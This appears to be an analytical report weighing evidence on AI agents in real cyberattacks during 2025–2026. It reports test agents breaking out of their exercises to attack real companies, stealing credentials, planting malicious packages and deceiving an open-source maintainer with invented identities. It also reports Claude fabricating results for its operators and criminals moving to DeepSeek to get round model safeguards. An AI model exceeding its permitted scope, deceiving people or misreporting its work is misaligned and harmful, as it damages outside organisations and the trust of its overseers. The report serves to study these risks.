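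Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts. Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the first warnings did not get a quick enough response. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was clean. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement because it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

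OpenAI took longer to notice. On 27 June an alert led its staff to unexpected agent activity inside its own network, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, and cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after it happened, and made this public the next day.

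OpenAI found the connection through another alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying server.

The events of 19 July also provide the best evidence on persistence in any of these cases. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. But OpenAI had not yet discovered the earlier break-in, so nobody had tried to shut the intruders out.

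OpenAI concludes that its agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face was a working company with real monitoring, which no range has offered, but it may not have been fully hardened in Irregular's sense. The outside investigators did not check how far the compromise went, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The account of the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, although Hugging Face published the main points before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

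### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth case, from January, emerged in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases a single agent was working on a capture-the-flag task that Irregular had built. The instructions told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access. The four cases covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, though the attacks on real systems took up only part of that time. The table draws on both of Anthropic's accounts.

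| Model | Stages reached on real systems | Harm | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploitation, and changes that made it easier to return | Administrator access to one system, stolen credentials, one person's information read | The agent used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Exploitation, exfiltration | Credentials and several hundred rows of user data taken, a user account deleted | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent lost access |
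| Claude Mythos 5 | Exploitation, exfiltration, lateral movement | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems; the agent entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Exploitation, lateral movement, an attempt at persistence | Files downloaded and a remote-control program installed | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 case is the most informative about how hard real targets are. The agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking a simulated target that was built to be difficult, and never found the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, and within 45 actions it was downloading the email addresses of all the company's users.

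The Mythos 5 case depended more on luck, though it looks more sophisticated. The agent published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour before the site's automated defences removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that firm's database. The agent had not targeted or even identified the firm beforehand.

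None of the victims is known to have noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected an intruder. Anthropic itself took about seven months to notice the January incident and about three months to notice the earliest of the other three, which happened in April.

According to Anthropic, these agents were not trying to hide. Its July account attributed this kind of conduct to a sincere belief that everything was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, because Mythos 5 in particular had dismissed good evidence that its surroundings were real. The change matters little for judging the agents' ability. Two companies failed to notice an intruder that made no effort to hide, so their networks were a much easier test than the monitored ones in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* exercises.

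### Google and Meta

According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google's incidents took place in May, also in an exercise by Irregular, but became public only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. By then, Google was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

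Gemini models got into the protected systems of three companies. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case. In the others it used publicly available credentials, according to *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Google has told the companies and changed its testing procedures. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models took no information. If so, the incidents are evidence of reconnaissance and exploitation but not of the later stages.

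CNN reported Meta's case in August. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, lists Meta among four developers whose models reached real systems during security tests that summer, but it gives no details of what Meta's model did, so the case adds little.

### AISI's own incident

AISI's agents behaved the most strangely and got the least far. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and roughly one in five of its runs was affected. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

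In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Another person, who suspected the code was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that this gave the agent a brief foothold, with full control inside that environment, where it looked around and tried to establish persistence but recovered nothing.

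AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged the behaviour sooner. AISI has found no real-world harm, but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

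Unlike AISI's published ranges, the incident also included a real person to deceive. An agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer without being told to, and the maintainer saw through it. This is weak evidence about how an ordinary office worker would respond, because it is a single case and a maintainer's job includes distrusting strangers' code.

### Mostly exposed passwords

In most of the cases Martin lists, the models got in by basic means, including exposed credentials. Google's model guessed a password or used public ones. Anthropic says Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and that it found no complex vulnerabilities. Even the Hugging Face attack started from exposed logins.

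Hugging Face is still the clear exception, because the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said in its first public statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) that its agents did this without access to the source code. They also used exposed credentials, the usual method, to enter four accounts on four other services. The Mythos 5 package and the attempted deception at AISI are exceptions of another kind, because both relied on outsiders to run the agent's code.

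The easy targets in these tests may understate what agents can do, because the agents had no reason to try anything harder. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 systems before breaking into a badly protected one, which doesn't show whether it could have broken into a well-protected one. At Hugging Face, easy methods were not enough, and the agents went further.

The same fact limits what the cases show about an attacker who wants one particular victim, such as Pellworth Medical. The Opus 4.7 agent attacked a company that happened to share a name with its target, and the Mythos 5 agent entered a company that happened to run its software. These cases are good evidence that an unattended agent can break into some organisation. Only the Hugging Face attack shows agents choosing a particular organisation and persisting until they obtained what they were seeking from it, and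 that attack took hundreds of agents.

### What the incidents can't measure

We can't calculate from these incidents how often agents succeed when they attack real systems. Anthropic's three July cases involved six of 141,006 runs, but in nearly all the other runs the agent stayed within its exercise, so the fraction measures how often agents strayed, not how often they succeeded after straying. AISI's ten of 122 runs have the same problem, and they weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

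No deliberate attacker took part either, and it is hard to say whether a deliberate attack would have gone better or worse. An operator might have kept the agents from wasting thousands of actions and told them which data was worth stealing. But a criminal also has to avoid arrest, keep access long enough to profit from it and get paid. According to Fortune, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran every potentially destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulated its effect, so they didn't show whether they could have shut the company down.

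The unusual test conditions matter most for the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. It had also given some agents far more computing than its customers can buy. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without leaving its intended scope. Agents with a solvable task and an ordinary amount of computing would probably attack outsiders less often. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will attack outsiders in normal use, but they still show what these agents could do once they had started.

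The testers had also switched off or reduced the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI has since found that agents in ExploitGym attack outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they run with its standard ChatGPT software and instructions. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both results are about what customers could do with these companies' own products, so they don't show what attackers could do with open-weight models.

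The list of cases is probably incomplete. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, its first search missed an incident, and the victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Developers that never search their records won't find incidents to disclose. The cases are also less varied than they look, because Irregular built the exercises that led to Anthropic's four incidents and Google's three break-ins.

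Some commentators suspected the opposite bias, that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicised the incidents to show off their models, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The companies do gain from looking powerful, but Hugging Face had called in forensic specialists and reported a crime before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and Google's incidents stayed out of the news for four months. OpenAI's description of the intrusion as an "unprecedented cyber incident" deserves some scepticism, but Hugging Face's own records support that the intrusion happened.

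## The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that were using Claude Code. Over the next ten days it traced the activity to an espionage operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, is the fullest public description of an agent working through a whole campaign under human supervision.

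The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, put the number at up to four, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Some of the successful intrusions yielded sensitive information. Anthropic said the group did not break into the US government.

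Four of the 30 attempts succeeded, or about 13%. That is a low rate for a spy agency, which wants particular victims. But Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the first attack it confirmed and then banned the accounts, so some attempts may have been unfinished. It did not publish how far each failed attempt got, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate for any single stage.

### What Claude did and what people did

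People chose the targets. An operator entered the name of an organisation or its network, and a scaffold the group had already built set Claude to work. Anthropic describes the AI's part in this first phase as minimal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, chose their own target.

Reconnaissance was nearly autonomous. Claude surveyed several organisations at once, listed their systems, studied how their logins worked and looked for weak points. Inside one network the group had broken into, it mapped the internal systems and picked out the valuable databases. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude handed over a list of what it had found at the end of this phase, and did not start testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed it.

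In the exploitation phase, Claude looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and wrote up the results. An operator read the write-up and approved the break-in. Claude then carried it out and began exploring from the foothold it had gained. In Anthropic's example, this took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

Claude did most of the lateral movement too. It collected login details from the systems it had entered, worked out which other systems they opened, and used them to get in. Anthropic describes the human role inconsistently. In one passage people authorised the use of stolen logins for lateral movement in general, and in another they reviewed the logins and authorised access only to particularly sensitive systems.

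Anthropic found that Claude was most autonomous when collecting data. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours on the work and a person spent five to 20 minutes. The operator approved what to exfiltrate at the end, after Claude had already downloaded the results. The approval therefore seems to have determined what the group would keep and use, not whether data would leave the victim's database.

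The only detail on persistence comes from the same example, in which Claude created an extra account as a way back in. Claude also kept written records throughout the campaign so that a different operator could take over or resume after an interruption. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations. If so, people took over maintaining access, and the case provides little evidence about whether an agent could have done so for weeks.

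This puts the campaign at the third of the four degrees of automation, where an agent goes from task to task but stops for approval at a few points. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

### What the 80–90% counts

Anthropic has described its 80–90% figure as a share of several different things. In its full report, Anthropic said Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work and people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter post with the same title, it applied the figure to the whole campaign. A month later, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress two more versions, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his written statement he gave the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken statement as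 a share of the work that people previously had to do.

These are different quantities. "Tactical" work excludes choosing the targets, which humans did entirely themselves. Counting only the work people used to do would exclude scanning that ordinary software has done for decades, while counting all the campaign's tasks might include it.

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns in its records, but it has not published the calculation. Any measure that relies on the number of requests will give more weight to the agent's work, because the agent made several requests a second at its busiest. The shorter post originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Lee still repeated the original figure in *The AI-Powered Attack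 That Breaks Our Detection Model*, after the congressional hearing in December.

Even the corrected speed is weak evidence of autonomy. It rules out a person typing each request, but a simple script can work that fast. Anthropic's better argument is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which fits an agent reading through stolen files but not a chatbot explaining things to a hacker.

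In each of the two worked examples, the operator supplied about 3–5% of the working time, assuming the AI's shorter time goes with the operator's shorter time, and likewise for the longer times. That is well below the headline figure of 10–20%. Either people did a good deal of work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets and checking results, or the headline figure measures something other than time.

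The largest omission is the scaffold. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the operation and took a lot of human labour. Counting that labour makes a big difference to Claude's share of the work. Suppose the group spent 300 hours building the scaffold, and each of 30 targets took 20 hours of Claude's time and two of an operator's. Claude's share would be 91% without the building time and 63% with it. If the group reused the scaffold on 300 targets, Claude's share would be 87%, even with the building time included. These hours are invented, but the real share must also depend on how often the group could reuse the scaffold.

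Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. Claude worked largely by running such tools, so some of the 80–90% of the work attributed to it may be work that an attacker without AI would also have automated.

### Four to six decisions

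The other well-known number appears only in the shorter post, where Anthropic wrote that people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report gives no total but describes five decisions: the choice of target, the move to exploitation, the use of stolen logins, access to sensitive systems and the final selection of data. The review after reconnaissance that Klein described makes six, so the range is plausible.

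The meaning of "per hacking campaign" is less clear. Anthropic writes that operators began campaigns by entering a target, which suggests one campaign for each organisation. If so, 30 targets would require up to 120–180 decisions, though the true total would be much lower because most attempts failed and probably never reached the later approvals. Lee took the number to cover the entire operation, which would mean much less work for the people involved. Anthropic has not said which reading is correct.

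A count of critical decisions also leaves out smaller interventions. Klein told *The Wall Street Journal* that operators sometimes told Claude to continue or stop, or said that a result looked wrong and asked whether it was sure. CyberScoop concluded that people were checking Claude's work constantly. Four to six is therefore best read as the number of approvals, and as a minimum for human involvement.

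On the other hand, approving an agent's work can give an operator little control over it. An operator who spends ten minutes on a summary of four hours' work sees only what the agent included. Claude decided which systems to examine, which flaws to pursue and which logins to try, and each choice narrowed what the operator could approve. Even an accurate count of human decisions may therefore overstate how much people directed the campaign.

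### Invented credentials and the cost of checking

Claude sometimes told its operators it had obtained logins that turned out not to work, or presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. According to Klein, it also reported getting into internal systems that it had not entered. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake in the university trial when it reported a failed login as successful.

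Anthropic has not published an error rate, and its accounts differ in emphasis. According to the full report, Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data. Graham testified that the models frequently invented things, but according to the shorter post this happened only occasionally.

Graham testified that the operators had to validate every claimed result carefully, which limited how effective the operation was. Some results are quick to check, because anyone can test a login by trying it. Working out whether a supposedly secret document is already public takes longer and requires someone who knows the subject. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the checking took, but careful checking of every result is hard to fit into the two to 20 minutes that its worked examples allow. The checking may account for part of the gap between those examples and the 10–20%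 of effort that Anthropic assigns to people.

Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which was a fair description of models in September 2025. Since then, the two Astra models have taken over Zero Energy without anyone checking their work along the way. On that range, however, an agent that relied on a false result lost only time, and nobody was trying to detect the agent.

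### The objections, and the replies

Much of the criticism was about evidence. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files that the attackers used, which investigators often release so that other organisations can look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

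Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham confirmed this under oath in his testimony. Private sharing helps those partners defend themselves, but nobody else can use it to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic can publish such material, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a section for indicators of compromise in the case of a Russian espionage group.

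Another complaint was that Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer. Anthropic did have something to gain, since the report makes Claude look formidable and advises security teams to adopt AI, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But Anthropic also disclosed that attackers had misused Claude for up to two weeks before it noticed, that most of the attacks had failed and that Claude had made things up, which an advertisement would probably have left out. These disclosures make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the whole story, but they don't make the percentages any more exact. Graham's testimony under oath doesn't either, because he and Klein both relied on Anthropic's own investigation.

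In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else could. Other evidence largely answers his objection. About a month later, Lin and colleagues reported that ARTEMIS, using models available in 2025, had beaten nine of ten professionals on a live network. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that GTG-1002 did what Anthropic described, but a well-built scaffold could plausibly have got that much work out of the models of the time.

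Critics also said the tools were not new. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Beaumont told Ars Technica, which compared the advance to older hacking toolkits that had helped attackers without making them much more dangerous. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic argues that the campaign was still novel because one agent linked all the stages together.

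Anthropic's follow-up study provides some evidence for this. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk. They attribute the difference to how the group chained its techniques. However, Anthropic devised the score to show how concerning a case of misuse is, not to predict whether an attack will succeed. Ars Technica asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations with ordinary methods. The score can't settle that, and nobody knows the answer because there is no comparison group.

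Beaumont expected existing defences to detect these tools. Anthropic's account doesn't settle that either, because it leaves out whether any victims had noticed the intruders before Anthropic warned them.

### Who was behind it

In November, Anthropic published little of its evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that tracing attacks was complex and accused the United States of smearing China. Graham testified in December that the network the operators used to hide their location pointed to China, that the targets matched known Chinese interests, and that the operators worked Chinese business hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off,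 and that he could not reveal all of the evidence.

The office hours are also evidence about Claude's autonomy. A fully autonomous agent could have worked through the night, so if Claude's activity stopped when the operators went to lunch, they were supervising it fairly closely. But Anthropic may have been describing only when people sent instructions, in which case Claude could have kept working alone between them.

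Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they might have wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. Graham thought they used Claude because American models were the best available.

MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in April 2026, describing the group as a "likely China nexus" espionage actor and listing about two dozen techniques. It cites Anthropic's report for every technique, so the entry adds no new evidence that the events took place. The entry does show that a respected outside body found the account credible enough to record.

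The entry also lists no techniques from MITRE's lateral movement tactic, although its summary mentions lateral movement. Guru and colleagues, who had access to Anthropic's records, do report such techniques. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's word that Claude carried out lateral movement, one of the hardest things it is supposed to have done.

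## Criminal and state campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic could follow how the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used the model, because they were using its own product. But security companies disclosed most of the AI-run attacks reported in 2026. These companies examine a victim's machines after a break-in, or find a server that the attackers left open, so they often know more about what happened to the victim than about what the operator told the agents to do.

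Most of the cases come from reports by Google, whose Threat Intelligence Group works with its incident response firm Mandiant, and by Unit 42, the research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. TrendAI, a division of the security company Trend Micro, has analysed attacks on Japan.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In Google's main case in September, a suspected criminal who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems ran a group of AI agents from them. The agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). They did the scanning and collecting, and handled errors as they came up. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year.

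The agents therefore began from a foothold, as the models on Zero Energy effectively did. The case is good evidence that agents can do reconnaissance and collect logins on a large scale without an operator, but it doesn't show whether they could have gained the initial access to the cloud systems. Stolen logins also don't all lead to break-ins, since some will have expired and others give access to nothing of value.

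ITPro reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the operation within the six hours, using only a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions. Jacob Klein of Anthropic had called the scaffold the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign. If a chatbot can now assemble one in an afternoon, the largest human contribution to that campaign has shrunk a great deal. Some of the instructions were written beforehand, though, so the full preparation probably took longer than six hours.

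Google did not present this as a fully automated attack. It said in the same report, the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, was more worried about speed and expects criminals to prefer attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

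### A ransomware attack in ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransomware attack that went much deeper into one victim, a company that Unit 42 responded for but did not name. The attacker broke in through an internet-facing service. Agents then mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords and used what they found to get administrator access. They also abused the system that builds the company's software and obtained keys to its cloud AI services. The operation took less than ten hours and used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, compared with 30 for the espionage group GTG-1002.

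Unit 42 estimates that human specialists would have needed about two weeks, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Two weeks is about 34 times as long as ten hours in calendar time, or eight times as long if counted as ten eight-hour working days. The labour saving may be more than eightfold, because Unit 42 compares the attack to the work of several teams.

Unit 42's diagram of the attack shows a person who "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions" while specialised agents carry out the tasks, although its account opens with the less precise claim that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously". The case therefore belongs somewhere in the middle of the four degrees of automation. The number of decisions the person made isn't known, so it can't be compared with the four to six approvals in the 2025 campaign.

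The attack is also the best evidence so far on persistence in a deliberate attack. The agents created overlapping ways back in across five parts of the company's systems, including its cloud accounts and its build system, which makes a clean-up harder because defenders have to find them all. They also tried to plant one in the code that sets up the company's cloud, but a rule protecting that code from unapproved changes stopped them. Unit 42 doesn't report whether any of the ways back in survived, so the case doesn't show that an agent can keep its access while defenders try to remove it.

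In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, IDC analyst Sakshi Grover argues that each of the company's platforms may have had its own protections, but the agents used the links between them to move from one system to the next. At Pellworth Medical, a login left in old code might open the store of administrator passwords, which would open the contracts database. The steps are easy, but finding them means reading a lot of dull material, which agents do quickly.

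The evidence that AI did the work is fairly strong but indirect. Unit 42 found files that agents had used to pass information to one another, signs of calls to several AI models at once, and scripts that it judged, with high confidence, to be AI-generated. The attacker also said during the ransom negotiations that AI had done the work, and left the victim an 80-page audit of its security failings. The attacker's claim is weaker evidence than the technical traces, because an extortionist has good reason to look formidable.

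### An agent that failed and an operator who didn't

A case that Unit 42 published in July gives the clearest comparison of hacking with an agent and hacking by hand, because the same attacker used both methods. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source agent program and gave it orders through a messaging app. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, some through the agent and others by hand.

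Unit 42 recovered the record of one of the agent's sessions, from 7 May, and found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent chose a known flaw in one product, downloaded public attack code and searched the internet for installations. It found 84, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided the product wasn't worth pursuing, compared ten families of products by how many installations were exposed and how serious their known flaws were, and picked a better candidate. It sampled 100 of the new product's roughly 25,000 installations in China, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack only worked on pages that anyone could open without logging in, and the agent found no such pages. It scanned more than 50 other systems with the same result, and the record ends there.

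The operator's manual campaigns were more successful. Unit 42 confirmed that they took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. IT Brew counts only the three data thefts as successes. The 14 make up about 3% of the 460 known targets. The figure of 460 is a minimum, because the attacker had already deleted a file listing an unknown number of others.

The agent never got a foothold, so the session provides no evidence about the stages after exploitation. Unit 42's conclusion that the workflow confirms a working "end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" therefore goes beyond its evidence. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, since it would have compromised targets with weaker settings. That is plausible, but attacking real systems is difficult because their settings vary.

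The session does show competent reconnaissance. The agent noticed why an attack had failed, dropped a poor lead and found a better one. Many agents in AgentCyberRange failed to do this on simulated networks. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. A person with an ordinary scanning tool could also have checked 40 addresses in minutes, so the time saved was probably in researching the flaws and choosing among them.

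The operator let the agent attack Chinese systems indiscriminately, but spent several days carefully attacking a government body in Malaysia by hand, which suggests that it was the real target. AI may have helped with the manual work too. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folders used to develop the successful attacks, but the Codex conversations were gone.

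DeepSeek was probably not the attacker's first choice. Unit 42 thinks the safeguards on American models made them less useful for unattended attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused some requests and had led it to disable an account it believes belonged to the same attacker.

### Ready-made attack frameworks

By autumn, attackers no longer had to build their own agent frameworks, because developers had published several for penetration testing that anyone could download and use against someone else's network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) responds to a series of highly automated intrusions carried out with one of these frameworks, ARTEX, and similar tools. Attackers had used ARTEX against organisations in South Korea and Japan.

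TrendAI found three more campaigns against Japanese targets by analysing servers that the attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. There is no evidence that the same people ran all three, and they used AI to very different degrees.

| Campaign | What the AI did | When | What the attackers achieved |
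|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI platform | 44 agents ran a standard workflow | October 2026 | Tested at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, for weaknesses |
| Operator with a chatbot | Helped with planning and tool-making | 24 days in August and September | Stole land and commercial records, Windows logins and email data |
| Experienced operator | Wrote tools and scripts | At least six campaigns, January to October | Struck exposed remote-access devices and business servers |

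The CyberStrikeAI case is the most automated of the three. The platform's workflow runs from reconnaissance through persistence and exfiltration to writing the final report, and TrendAI found a report in the same format for each of the 19 organisations. But TrendAI describes the activity against them as "validation activity", which probably means that the agents checked whether weaknesses were real, and this falls well short of 19 break-ins. What the agents did is therefore strong evidence on reconnaissance and the beginning of exploitation, but weak evidence on the later stages, even though the platform was built to cover them.

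The clearest theft in the table occurred in the campaign led by a person. The operator got into a mapping server that still had its default password, which requires little or no help from AI. This single case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the DeepSeek case, where all the confirmed damage also came from the attacker's manual work.

Two reports describe another free framework, Cairn, differently. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) says that attackers used it to breach targets autonomously. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google saw an attacker use Cairn during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and that Google cites such frameworks as tools that automate separate steps of an attack. The two companies may have observed different attackers.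 If so, the same framework can support different degrees of automation, and finding it on a network doesn't show how much of the attack a person carried out.

Another attacker adapted a framework called PentAGI and used it for reconnaissance from late August to early October, looking for weaknesses in a wide range of Asian organisations.

### exploit_agent and the "first fully automated" attack

In November 2026, Google said that it had found a fully autonomous pipeline in use, two months after saying that it had seen none. The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* is a system that Google calls exploit_agent.

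Google found the system on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that its owner had left exposed. As Riley describes it, the system watches popular web software for security updates and compares the code before and after each one, which often reveals the flaw that the update fixed. It then drafts an attack on that flaw and launches it automatically. The system used several commercial models and others that the attackers ran themselves. Data on the server pointed mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

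Press accounts disagree about how much of this ran without people. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, opens by saying that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto later quotes a narrower claim from Google, that it has for the first time seen attackers "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no person involved. Of the five stages, that covers some of reconnaissance and all of exploitation. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, and Riley both keep to the narrower claim in their headlines. The boldest version is Free Press Journal's headline, *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*.

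Google's narrower wording fits the evidence better. The staging server held stolen data, so a person or an agent completed the later stages for at least some victims. It also held scripts for exploring networks from the inside, guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder return to a hacked website. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. But neither Riley nor Otto reports that the agents ran these scripts. A person could have run them after the agents broke in, as attackers did before agents existed. The concentration on French media and education also suggests that a person chose the targets, because software that attacked every vulnerable website would probably have hit a more varied set.

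"Vulnerability discovery" also needs qualifying, because exploit_agent looked for flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, and a fix indicates where to look. This is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Epoch AI tested something similar in October, when an open-weight model built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find exploiting fixed flaws more efficient than looking for zero-days. It works only against organisations that are slow to install updates, but there are many of them.

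exploit_agent seems to be the first reported case in which criminals deliberately ran exploitation unattended and succeeded, although neither Riley nor Otto gives a number of victims or a success rate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had already gone through all five stages with no person directing them, but nobody had meant them to attack the company. The DeepSeek agent had attacked real systems unattended in May, but it failed. Google named no group or country. The description "Russian-speaking" is based on Russian comments in the code, which is thin evidence because attackers copy and share one another's tools.

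### Campaigns linked to states

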